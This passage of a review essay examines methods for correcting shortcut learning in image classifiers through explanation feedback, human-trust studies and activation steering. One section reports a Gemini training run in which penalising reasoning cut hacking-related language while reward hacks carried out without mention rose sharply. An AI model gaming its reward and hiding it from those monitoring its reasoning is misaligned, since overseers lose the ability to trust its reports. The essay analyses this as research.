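The heatmaps shifted towards the people, and shifted most with the combined method. Accuracy usually fell by a few points, and by more than eight in the CAIPI version with the best overlap. Satriani and colleagues cite the rise from 74.6% to 75.4% as a sign that corrections can also improve accuracy, but that rise may reflect only one more photograph classified correctly. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 1,712, which leaves 118 images unaccounted for, and the accuracies of the uncorrected model and all six CAIPI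 versions each match a whole number of correct answers out of 118. If those images were the real test set, the corrected model got 89 right and the original got 88.

They also argue that corrections made the classifier fairer because its mistakes were split more evenly between women and men. Women made up 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% after CAIPI with five copies of confident images. But that version made many more mistakes in both groups, so the more even split doesn't seem like an improvement. Multiplying the shares by the error rates shows that misclassified women rose from about 14% of all test images to about 18%, and misclassified men from about 12% to 16%.

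The lost accuracy is also hard to interpret. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so any link between backgrounds and gender probably held in both. Accuracy on such a test would fall if the model stopped using the background, just as the lung model scores below the tag classifier at the hospital, but it would also fall if the corrections had simply damaged the model.

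The corrections also left some possible shortcuts in place. Inverting a snowboard's colours doesn't change its shape. The masks included people's clothes, so nothing discouraged the model from relying on clothing.

### Getting corrections from people

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had engineers make the corrections using DeepFuse, a system that lets a person edit heatmaps directly. DeepFuse gathers the images whose heatmaps overlap with surrounding objects, such as a snowboard in a photograph of a man. For each image, it suggests a boundary that leaves the object out, which the engineer can accept or redraw. It then retrains the model to reduce both its wrong predictions and the mismatch between its heatmaps and the confirmed boundaries, and shows the heatmaps and accuracy before and after retraining.

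Twelve experienced engineers used DeepFuse over two days to revise a gender classifier. Every engineer's final model had better accuracy and better heatmaps than the leading existing techniques produced. This result is more relevant to steering interfaces than the simulated studies are, because real people decided what to correct. But we can't tell how much their decisions added, because DeepFuse proposed the boundaries itself. It would have been useful to compare their models with a version that accepted every suggestion automatically. The better heatmaps are also less impressive than the better accuracy, because the training aimed for them directly.

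Drawing boundaries takes time, and the five engineers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed before building DeepFuse already found inspecting heatmaps exhausting. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers with Simple Yes-no Feedback* reduces the job to yes-or-no answers about the model's explanations. Its method, CRAYON, has two versions. One uses the answers to guide heatmaps towards relevant regions, and the other removes neurons that respond to irrelevant features. On three standard image datasets, CRAYON did as well as or better than methods that need more detailed feedback.

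That is a good trade if it holds up in practice, although a reviewer who answers "no" doesn't tell the program which part of the explanation was wrong. Removing neurons changes the model's internal workings more directly than reshaping a heatmap does. It could still leave a shortcut in place if the model stores the same information elsewhere, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected it did with the corner text in X-rays.

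In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR computer-vision conference, 2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues ask even less of the expert, who writes a short description of how to recognise each class. For each training image, a program then divides the heatmap into a few regions. A vision-language model receives the image, the regions and the description, and generates an argument about whether each region is relevant. A language model converts the argument into a yes or no, and the rejected regions form the matrix A in the penalty from Ross and colleagues.

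One approach saves money by sending only the images the classifier is most confident about, on the theory that shortcuts are easier to learn and so produce confident answers. This seems to work. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the images chosen this way had a hospital tag, compared with 25% of images chosen at random and 2% of those the classifier was least sure about.

The knee data closely resembles the invented hospital's, but with the link reversed. Half of the healthy knees in the training set had a tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. In the 400 test images, tags were equally common in both groups. Koebler and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, which before correction was arthritic knees with a tag. Correction raised that accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points over seven training runs, without lowering overall accuracy.

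On digits with grey patches, accuracy rose as the penalty's weight, λ₁, increased, then dropped sharply once the penalty far outweighed the term for right answers.

The choice of vision-language model also made a difference, though less than one might expect. With GPT-4o, the main choice, 87% of the rejected knee regions contained part of a tag. With the newer GPT-5, the figure was 100%, and the worst group improved by 20 points. With the small GPT-4o-mini, it was only 42%, but the worst group still improved by nine points. Perhaps a minority of good corrections is enough, or perhaps penalising even the wrong heatmap regions helps somewhat. If the second explanation is right, some of the improvement in the main experiment didn't depend on the expert's knowledge.

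Eighteen people with a data-science background also compared heatmaps from before and after the correction, and in 86% of cases they judged the later ones closer to what they expected. The explanations had therefore become more plausible, but the test with balanced tags is much stronger evidence that the model had changed.

### A better explanation of the same behaviour

The penalty acts on a gradient, which describes only how the model responds to tiny changes in the input. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be too small to be informative for inputs far from the model's decision boundary. A model can therefore have almost no gradient at the tag and still depend on it.

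Suppose the brightness t of the tag runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the model adds this amount to its score for disease:

contribution = 4 / (1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5)))

This function stays close to 0 until t is nearly 0.5, then jumps and stays close to 4. At t = 1 the slope is only 0.004, so on a tagged scan with a total score of 2 the penalty is less than 0.00001 (with λ₁ = 1). A gradient heatmap would show a dark corner, but erasing the tag would lower the score from 2 to −2 and the probability of disease from 88% to 12%. The function is invented, and training may rarely produce anything so extreme. The test results on grey patches suggest that the penalty usually does change behaviour. Still, because the correction was designed to clean the heatmap, a clean heatmap afterwards is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the tag.

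*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a parallel case from language-model training. In a Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to get a high training score without doing the task as intended. Hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

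*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The features of solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common over the run. If hacks increased by the same proportion, 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126, 46 of them silent. Open hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

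In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, so it's fairly likely that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

The parallel with penalising written reasoning has limits, and that case involved no reviewer or steering interface. A gradient is a property of the function that the model computes, so training can't change the gradient without changing the function at least slightly. Written reasoning is much less closely tied to what a model does. Correcting a heatmap is therefore probably safer than penalising written reasoning, but both target the explanation in the hope that the behaviour will change too.

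### Moving to another shortcut

A correction can also work as intended without improving the model. Ross and colleagues used artificial images of five by five coloured pixels to show how this could happen. In one class, the four corners matched and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and the network always learned the corner rule.

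When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top row. When they blocked both rules, it did no better than guessing. At intermediate settings, it used a mixture of the two rules. The switch required corrections on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training step included some corrected images.

Neither rule was a shortcut, since both were legitimate ways to classify the images. The experiment shows only that a model that can't use one good predictor will use another, and it provides little evidence about how often the replacement is a bad one. The hospital's model could switch to the distinctive contrast of one scanner, and the gender classifier could switch to clothing.

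Ross and colleagues used this behaviour. Their program trains a model, marks whatever that model relied on most, trains another that must avoid it, and repeats until accuracy collapses or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then compare several accurate models and choose the one with the best reasons. The method is appealing because the expert sees the likely substitutes before choosing.

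Koebler and colleagues limited the possible substitutes differently. The planted shortcut in the skin lesion photographs was a coloured bandage, but their system rejected every region outside the lesion, even in images without a bandage. That could also remove shadows and reflections that nobody had noticed, but it wouldn't help with a misleading pattern inside the lesion.

### Counting the same evidence twice

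Reviewers form their judgements while looking at a display based on the training data, so those judgements may not be the independent source of knowledge assumed so far. If the display leads a reviewer to agree that a feature matters, the program may treat that agreement as new evidence, making the model more certain without any new information.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, worked out a correction. Let m be the probability the machine displays that a feature is relevant, and r the reviewer's answer. They assume that the reviewer combines the machine's estimate with their own knowledge in the way probability theory recommends. The reviewer's own contribution, A, then follows from the odds:

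A / (1 − A) = [r / (1 − r)] / [m / (1 − m)]

If the machine displays 0.9 and the reviewer leaves it at 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 / 9 = 1, so A = 0.5 and the reviewer has added no new evidence. A program that treated the reviewer's 0.9 as new evidence would multiply the odds (9 × 9 = 81) and raise its estimate to 0.988.

The formula also gives more weight to disagreement, because a reviewer must have strong knowledge to move far from the displayed estimate. In the experiment, the machine put the relevance of the word "recommend" at 0.16, and people who saw that estimate gave an average answer of 0.74. If one person had given that answer, the odds would be 2.85 / 0.19 = 15, or A = 0.94.

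The task was to predict star ratings from the text of kitchen-product reviews, with only 500 reviews for training. Participants used sliders to rate how relevant 70 words and phrases were. Of the 45 people in the analysis, 23 saw sliders that started at zero and 22 saw sliders that started at the machine's estimates. The table shows the average squared error on 4,649 new reviews; lower error is better.

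| Display | No feedback | Feedback used directly | Feedback after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliders start at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | not applicable |
| Sliders start at the machine's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Feedback helped in both groups. The correction lowered the error further for all 22 people who had seen the estimates, increasing the benefit of their feedback by about 40%. The average improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁷).

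The experiment is less clear about how much harm double counting did. Without the correction, feedback from people who had seen the estimates was just as good as feedback from those who hadn't. The correction may also have gone too far. Among people who never saw the estimates, answers had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because the people and the machine were often both right. Seeing the estimates raised this to 0.46, but the correction lowered it to about zero, so it probably also removed some agreement that didn't come from seeing the estimates. Ten of the 22 said they hadn't considered the estimates much, and for them the assumption behind the formula looks doubtful. Applying the same correction to the answers of people who hadn't seen the estimates would have helped to show whether the gain came from undoing the influence of the display.

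Most of these words were reasonable clues to a rating, so the study wasn't about shortcuts, but the same process could strengthen one. If an interface showed a 90% chance that the corner of a scan was relevant, a reviewer unsure what the corner contained might accept that estimate. The reviewer's approval would then raise the program's confidence in the tag.

### Testing where the shortcut no longer works

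A model can keep a shortcut even after its heatmaps improve, its accuracy on the usual test rises and a reviewer approves it. Its performance on held-out data where the shortcut is absent or reversed shows whether it still relies on the shortcut. For the bird classifier, this data could include pictures of landbirds against water, an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. For a gender classifier, it could include photographs of women with snowboards. Sun and colleagues write that an attacker might use such photographs to lower a model's accuracy, which also makes them a good test.

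The table shows this for four models that a hospital might have after a round of correction. It assumes lungs alone give 88% accuracy and contrast alone gives 90% at this hospital. "Swapped" means every tagged scan loses its tag and every untagged scan gains one. The clinic in the last column has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and its scans have no tags and uniform contrast.

| What the model uses | Hospital's usual test | Tags erased | Tags swapped | Another clinic |
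| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag | 92.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 50% |
| Tag if present, otherwise lungs | 91.2% | 88% | 46.8% | 88% |
| Scanner contrast | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Lungs | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The only model worth keeping scores lowest on the usual test. Erasing the tags exposes the first model but not the second, which the one-sided CAIPI correction could produce. Swapping the tags exposes both. Neither test detects the model that relies on contrast instead of the tag, because the contrast still matches the diagnosis. Detecting that model requires data from another source, or someone who thinks to change the contrast.

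The reviewer also has to make corrections without looking at the test data. Daee and colleagues warn that once people adjust a model in response to its results on a validation set, that set effectively becomes training data. A hospital that kept revising its classifier until it passed the swapped-tag test would need a fresh set of scans to find out whether the revisions had worked.

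## How giving corrections changes a reviewer's confidence in the model

Correcting a model may change how much a reviewer trusts it, regardless of what the corrections did to the model. Research on forecasting suggests that people are more willing to use a flawed model when they have some control over it, so a reviewer who has made corrections could approve a model that still has its shortcut. But people who spend time fixing a model's mistakes may also remember those mistakes better and think less of the model, which could lead a reviewer to reject it even after the shortcut is gone.

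### A little control makes a flawed model more acceptable

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid 288 people to predict how high school students ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. Among those who had to accept all of its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20.

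The amount of control hardly mattered. In another study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10 or five points, 71% chose it, and 68% did when the limit was two points. A two-point adjustment does very little to correct a model that is usually off by 17.5 points, so people can't have been choosing the model mainly because they expected to fix it.

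A third study looked at what people thought after making 10 forecasts. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't, though not significantly more confident that it had worked well. They also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and 30% of them chose to use it without any adjustments in the next round, compared with 12% of the others. Control seems to have raised confidence in the model itself, but Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own and so never learned how badly they would have done, which may account for some of the difference.

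Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect of control when 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. Among people who could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change them.

They also showed about half the participants how the model worked, using curves like those the data scientists saw in the census study. This made little difference, with 63.9% of the people who saw the curves choosing the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't (p = 0.72). That may be because people saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose. Still, being able to adjust the output seems to have mattered more than seeing how the model produced it.

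These results apply only partly to steering interfaces. Moving a forecast changes one output and leaves the model as it was. The models were also usually better than the participants, so choosing the model was normally sensible, which isn't true of a model with a serious shortcut. Still, if being able to move a forecast by two points is as reassuring as being able to move it by 10, a reviewer might also be reassured by a correction tool that barely affects the model.

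### Fixing mistakes may make them more memorable

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that asking people for feedback reduced their trust in the system. They showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs in three rounds of 30, with boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces. In 18 of the photographs, the system had missed a face or put a box around something else. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand beforehand, so the participants' feedback could not change them.

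Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also deleted the wrong boxes and drew the missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. Those who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01) but not large. Making corrections explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in the accuracy estimates.

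The effect was similar whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Participants noticed these changes, since those who saw the accuracy rise were more likely to say the system had improved. But the study didn't find that the changes significantly affected trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people found the model's mistakes more memorable because they had to correct them. Fixing a wrong result took time and attention, while confirming a correct one took very little effort. They add that people may have found making corrections inconvenient. The study didn't test what people remembered, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

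This result doesn't really contradict the forecasting studies. Most people in those studies decided whether to use a model before they had any experience of it, and their adjustments were optional. The crowd workers had to correct every mistake and gave their opinions afterwards. Someone could easily want to be able to correct a system and still think less of it after having to correct it 18 times.

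Another 2020 result is more troubling for steering. Among the people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system was using their input correctly than those who saw it stay the same. The researchers had fixed the rise in advance, so their corrections had not caused it. A reviewer who sees a higher test score after correcting a heatmap could also wrongly credit the correction for a rise that had another cause.

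### Three experiments with a model that never changed

In the 2020 study, the people who made corrections were also the ones who believed the system was learning from them, so either the correcting or the belief could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two. They used the same face-detection task, in which some people corrected the results and others only marked them as right or wrong, but they told only some people in each group that the system would learn. They also ran two experiments with text. In all three experiments, the system never learned, and its true accuracy was 80% in every round.

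| | Faces (107 people) | Text, same order for all (144 people) | Text, order varied (94 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Effect of type of feedback on perceived accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Effect of type of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |

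According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. This fairly describes the 2020 study but not the new results for faces, where neither making corrections nor being told that the system would learn had a significant effect on trust.

The effect of making corrections on perceived accuracy was borderline. The paper reports p = 0.050, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. People who made corrections were also more likely to say the system had got worse, a difference that only just reached significance. The groups averaged about 27 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. It also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. The new experiment makes the 2020 finding look less certain but doesn't refute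 it.

The comparison between people who did and didn't expect the system to learn may also have been weak. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, those who expected it to learn gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7, only slightly above neutral.

The clearest result for faces was that perceived accuracy fell between the first and last rounds. The fall didn't differ significantly between the groups, which included people who only marked results as right or wrong, so the effort of making corrections can't be the whole explanation.

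In the text experiments, a classifier sorted textbook passages into computer science and history and highlighted the five words that contributed most to each decision. Participants read 15 passages per round, and the classifier got 12 of them right. One group reviewed the results without any suggestion that the system would change. A second group corrected the classifications and rated how relevant the highlighted words were. A third group also replaced the highlighted words with better ones, which is close to explanatory interactive learning. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system would learn from their corrections.

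Reviewers in all three groups came to see the classifier as more accurate, so steering can't explain the increase. Spending time with the classifier and its explanations was enough to produce it.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the results for faces and text may differ because the text feedback was more subjective. A face is either there or it isn't, so correcting a box means fixing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own judgment. This could explain why making corrections didn't lower people's opinion of the text classifier, but not why people who made no corrections also thought the classifier was improving.

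Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. This would fit the results for all three groups, and it would be a problem because reviewers could find an explanation more convincing just because it was familiar. But the experiments didn't test the idea directly. The text task had explanations, while the boxes in the face task were only part of the answer. The two tasks also differed in material and number of examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary the tasks' subjectivity separately from these other differences.

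Some of the rise may also have come from the order of the passages. The round explained about 17% of the variation in accuracy estimates when everyone saw the passages in the same order, but only 4.5% when the order varied. The paper concludes that the fixed order didn't cause the rise, and the second text experiment does show that a rise occurs without it. But the smaller effect suggests that the fixed order may have made the original rise larger. The difference in effect may also be partly due to the participants, who were crowd workers in the first text experiment and computer science students in the second.

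### Whether anyone noticed the planted words

The researchers had altered the text classifier to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence of history, although the original model had correctly linked all three to computer science. These words weren't shortcuts in the strict sense, because they didn't help the model predict its training labels. But reviewers could see these wrong reasons on the screen. For example, a passage about computers might be labelled "history", with "hardware" highlighted as one of the reasons.

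People's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose while this fault stayed in place. Honeycutt and colleagues report accuracy estimates, trust, and average ratings of how relevant the highlighted words were, but not whether anyone noticed the planted words. The higher estimates therefore don't show that people missed them. Someone could have spotted "hardware" in the first round and still raised their estimate later because most of the classifications were right.

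The relevance ratings don't settle the question either. In the experiment with varied order, people rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first, which doesn't suggest they were becoming more alarmed. But each rating covered all the highlighted words in a passage, so a few strange words could have had little effect on the average.

The experiments should have produced better evidence, because one group edited the lists of words. The hit rate for planted words would be how often these participants removed "hardware" when the classifier used it as evidence of history, and the false alarm rate would be how often they removed a sensible word. Even a high hit rate wouldn't prove that they had recognised a general fault, because they could have rejected the word in one passage without realising that the classifier always misused it.

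The researchers checked whether people could recognise wrong classifications, and excluded anyone who accurately judged fewer than 75% of either the correct or the incorrect ones. The remaining participants were therefore reasonably good at noticing wrong outputs, but we still don't know whether they also noticed when the model's reasons were wrong.

### Early successes and early failures

The order in which a reviewer sees a model's successes and failures could also affect how carefully they check it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to use a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Some students began with rules the tool was good at checking, and others with rules it was bad at checking.

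Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes over the whole task. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, which is plausible, although the number of mistakes is only indirect evidence of reliance. Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at.

Explanations didn't help students predict what the tool would do with new images. Students were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

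A model whose shortcut works well will usually make a good first impression, as the tag classifier would on a handful of the invented hospital's scans. But the students couldn't correct the video tool, and correcting a model might keep people more alert.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, involving 713 people, on order effects when people correct a model. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face, with a box that supposedly showed which part of the image a fictitious classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

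In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. One group saw most of the errors in the first half of the session, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly. The timing of the errors made very little difference to the quality of the corrections. In all three groups, people's final boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the correct area, and trust ratings were nearly identical.

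The order in which people saw errors had a clear effect only on wrong boxes in photographs where the face was hard to find. Among people who saw more errors early, the final boxes covered 19% of the classifier's original box, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Perfect corrections would have left about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the right position by a quarter and the other half didn't overlap it at all. Early errors therefore made people only slightly less willing to follow the classifier.

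The second experiment had two sessions. In the first, the boxes were 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, depending on the group. The researchers then announced that the classifier had learned from everyone's feedback, and all three groups saw the same second session, with 60% accuracy. In that session, the groups no longer differed in how much they agreed with the classifier or trusted it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update. That would help reviewers judge a new version fairly, but it might also lead them to drop a well-founded suspicion too soon if the update had left the shortcut in place.

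This is good evidence that order effects needn't ruin people's corrections, and it came from larger samples and a more realistic correction task than the earlier studies. But participants knew from the instructions that the right explanation was a box enclosing the face, so they only had to find a face in a blurry picture. A reviewer who sees a heatmap spread across a lung scan doesn't know what the right explanation looks like, and has even less guidance if nobody suspects the shortcut.

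The corrections were also imperfect, covering only 69% of the correct area when the classifier's box was wrong and 62% when the face was hard to find. These figures help in judging methods that researchers have tested only with perfect simulated corrections, such as those that marked every grey patch exactly.

### When corrections really improve the model

The systems in these experiments never learned anything, so the experiments can't show whether people trust a model more when their corrections work. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, used a real model that predicted diabetes. They gave 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and other healthcare experts, some still in training, 10 minutes to improve the model by changing its training data. Participants could retrain it as often as they liked.

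Half of the participants manually chose which measurements the model could use, such as blood pressure or age, and set upper and lower limits on the values. The other half reviewed automatic fixes for problems in the data and selected which ones to apply. A dashboard showed both groups the quality of the data and which measurements influenced the model most.

With manual control, 84% of participants improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those with automatic fixes. That is about 31 and 25 people out of 37, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). The accuracy scores themselves give much stronger evidence in favour of manual control (p < 0.001). Participants with manual control also understood the model better after the task than before it, while the automatic group's improvement in understanding wasn't significant.

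Trust stayed about the same in both groups. Bhattacharya and colleagues present this as a success because the extra effort of manual control didn't put people off. But the result is less encouraging if trust should reflect how good the model is, because most participants ended up with a more accurate model than they started with, and their trust didn't rise significantly.

People with more accurate final models did not trust them significantly more. The correlation between final accuracy and trust was 0.21 with manual control and 0.05 with automatic fixes. With only 37 people in each group, the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.5, so trust may still have partly tracked accuracy. Comparing each person's change in trust with the change in their model's accuracy would have been more informative, because some people are more trusting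 than others.

Participants' comments suggest that some of their trust came from the dashboard. One wrote that "the data quality score gives me more confidence to trust the predictions". Several participants with manual control became sceptical when their changes made the model less accurate.

That reaction is sensible when accuracy is a good measure of the model, but a shortcut can make accuracy misleading. Getting the invented hospital's model to use the lungs instead of the tag would lower its score on the hospital's own test. A reviewer told to maximise accuracy would therefore probably undo the change, and might trust the model less afterwards. The diabetes study had no planted shortcut and measured success by accuracy, so it doesn't show whether healthcare experts would recognise such a correction as an improvement.

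### Why a change in confidence isn't a sign of better detection

People seem most likely to gain confidence in a model when it already works fairly well and they can make small, optional changes to it. Having to fix a series of obvious mistakes may lower their confidence, although the evidence comes mainly from the 2020 study. Their opinion of the model can also drift up or down over time without any corrections. A steering interface could produce any of these effects, depending on how it asks for feedback and which examples it shows.

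If correcting mistakes makes a reviewer suspicious of models in general, they will reject more models with shortcuts but also more sound ones, so lower confidence is not necessarily safer. The invented figures below are for a reviewer whose ability to tell the two kinds of model apart stays the same.

| Reviewer's confidence | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher than usual | 31% | 7% | 1.0 |
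| Usual | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Lower than usual | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |

If the interface only made a reviewer more or less willing to raise an alarm, an experiment that used only faulty models or only sound ones would make that change look like greater skill at finding shortcuts. With only faulty models, the reviewer would appear to improve as confidence fell, because the hit rate would rise from 50% to 69%. Higher confidence would look like the improvement if all the models were sound, because the false alarm rate would drop from 16% to 7%.

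The studies of corrections can't distinguish between these possibilities. Honeycutt and colleagues showed each person only one version of the face detector, which was reasonable because seeing several might have influenced people's opinions. None of the other studies asked people to sort models with shortcuts from models without them.

The kind of mistake that people remember also matters. The face detector's only problem was its mistakes, which were easy to see. The tag classifier's mistakes are mostly missed diagnoses on untagged scans. A reviewer who corrected those might well trust the classifier less and remember that it misses some sick patients, without ever suspecting that it relies on the tag.

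## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal features

A reviewer can become more or less confident in a model without learning anything about its reasons. Changing a suspected cause and running the model again provides better evidence. A reviewer can erase the hospital tag from an image, but it is difficult to change a photographed doctor from a woman to a man and leave everything else alone. Activation steering instead strengthens or weakens a feature inside the model while it runs.

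Changing the model's internal features could reduce over-trust because it lets reviewers test a convincing explanation. If the tag seems to be the main reason for a diagnosis, but switching off the tag feature leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the explanation.

### How the slider works

The test works best if the reviewer can switch off something that has a single meaning. Neurons rarely do, because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by rewriting the model's activity x, a list of numbers, as a sum of features:

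x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + … + b + error

Each feature has a fixed direction v and an activation a, which measures how strongly the feature is present in the input. The constant b is the same for every input, and the error is what the autoencoder doesn't capture. Training keeps the error small while allowing only a few features to be active at once, which makes each feature more likely to represent one thing. Training doesn't specify what each feature should represent, so the features need labels afterwards.

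SemanticLens is a web tool for examining what the parts of a network represent. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, combined the tool with steering and tested it on CLIP, a model that classifies a photograph by finding the written description that matches it best. Their procedure has four steps:

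1. An autoencoder decomposes CLIP's representation of the image into features.
2. The system labels each feature by comparing the images that activate it most with a list of possible descriptions.
3. It scores each feature's contribution to the prediction as R = a × ∂y/∂a, where y is the model's score for a class and ∂y/∂a is how fast that score changes with the feature's activation.
4. The reviewer chooses a feature, moves a slider m between −1 and 1, and runs the model again with the new activation a′ = a(1 + m).

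Setting m to −1 removes the feature, 0 leaves it alone, and 1 doubles it.

Suppose a tagged scan activates two features in the hospital's classifier, one for the tag and one for a lung shadow. The tag feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, so its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. The shadow feature has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.8, so its attribution is 0.8. The model adds the two attributions and subtracts 1, which gives a score of 1.8 for "diseased". The table shows what happens as the reviewer moves the tag's slider.

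| m | Tag activation | Score | Probability of disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 98% |

Removing the tag feature changes the diagnosis to "healthy", even though the shadow is still there. The attribution predicted the size of this change exactly, but only because the model in this example adds up its features. In the earlier example of a tag whose effect levels off, the slope at full brightness was 0.004, so the tag's attribution would be 0.004, even though removing the tag lowers the score by 4. Steering would expose the model's dependence on the tag, but SemanticLens ranks features by attribution, so the tag would be far down the list and the reviewer might never try removing it.

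The slider also has no effect on an inactive feature, because it multiplies the feature's activation, which is zero. On an untagged scan, the reviewer could move the tag's slider to either extreme and see no change. A shortcut nobody suspects is therefore still hard to find with steering, since the reviewer has to open an image where the feature is active.

### Eight practitioners and two faults

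Labarta and colleagues asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, seven of whom had never used activation steering, to investigate two faults in CLIP. In the first, text written over an image overrode what the image showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Participants examined two images for each fault, first with attributions alone and then with the sliders.

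| Outcome | Text over the image | Gender bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The published table lists an average of 1.3 attempts for the gender task, but the eight participants' rows average 1.5, the same figure as in the paper's text.

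Before steering, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. One participant, who had first trusted the explanations because they fit the image and the prediction, later described steering as "a kind of verification of my hypothesis". Five also mentioned, without being asked, limits to what they had learned, although one of them had called a successful correction "proof".

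Seeing how a model responds to an adjustment is a better basis for trust than finding its explanation plausible. But the change in participants' reasons for trust can't be credited to steering alone, because the sliders always came second, after participants had spent time with the task and the interface, and no control group continued without sliders. The study also recorded the reasons participants gave for their trust, not whether they became better at telling faulty models from sound ones, which it couldn't have tested because both models had faults.

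The tasks were also easier than real reviews. Participants saw the true label next to each image, and both faults involved something visible, either written words or the person's gender. One participant wondered whether steering would help with a problem they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect correction rate doesn't show how people would do with subtler faults.

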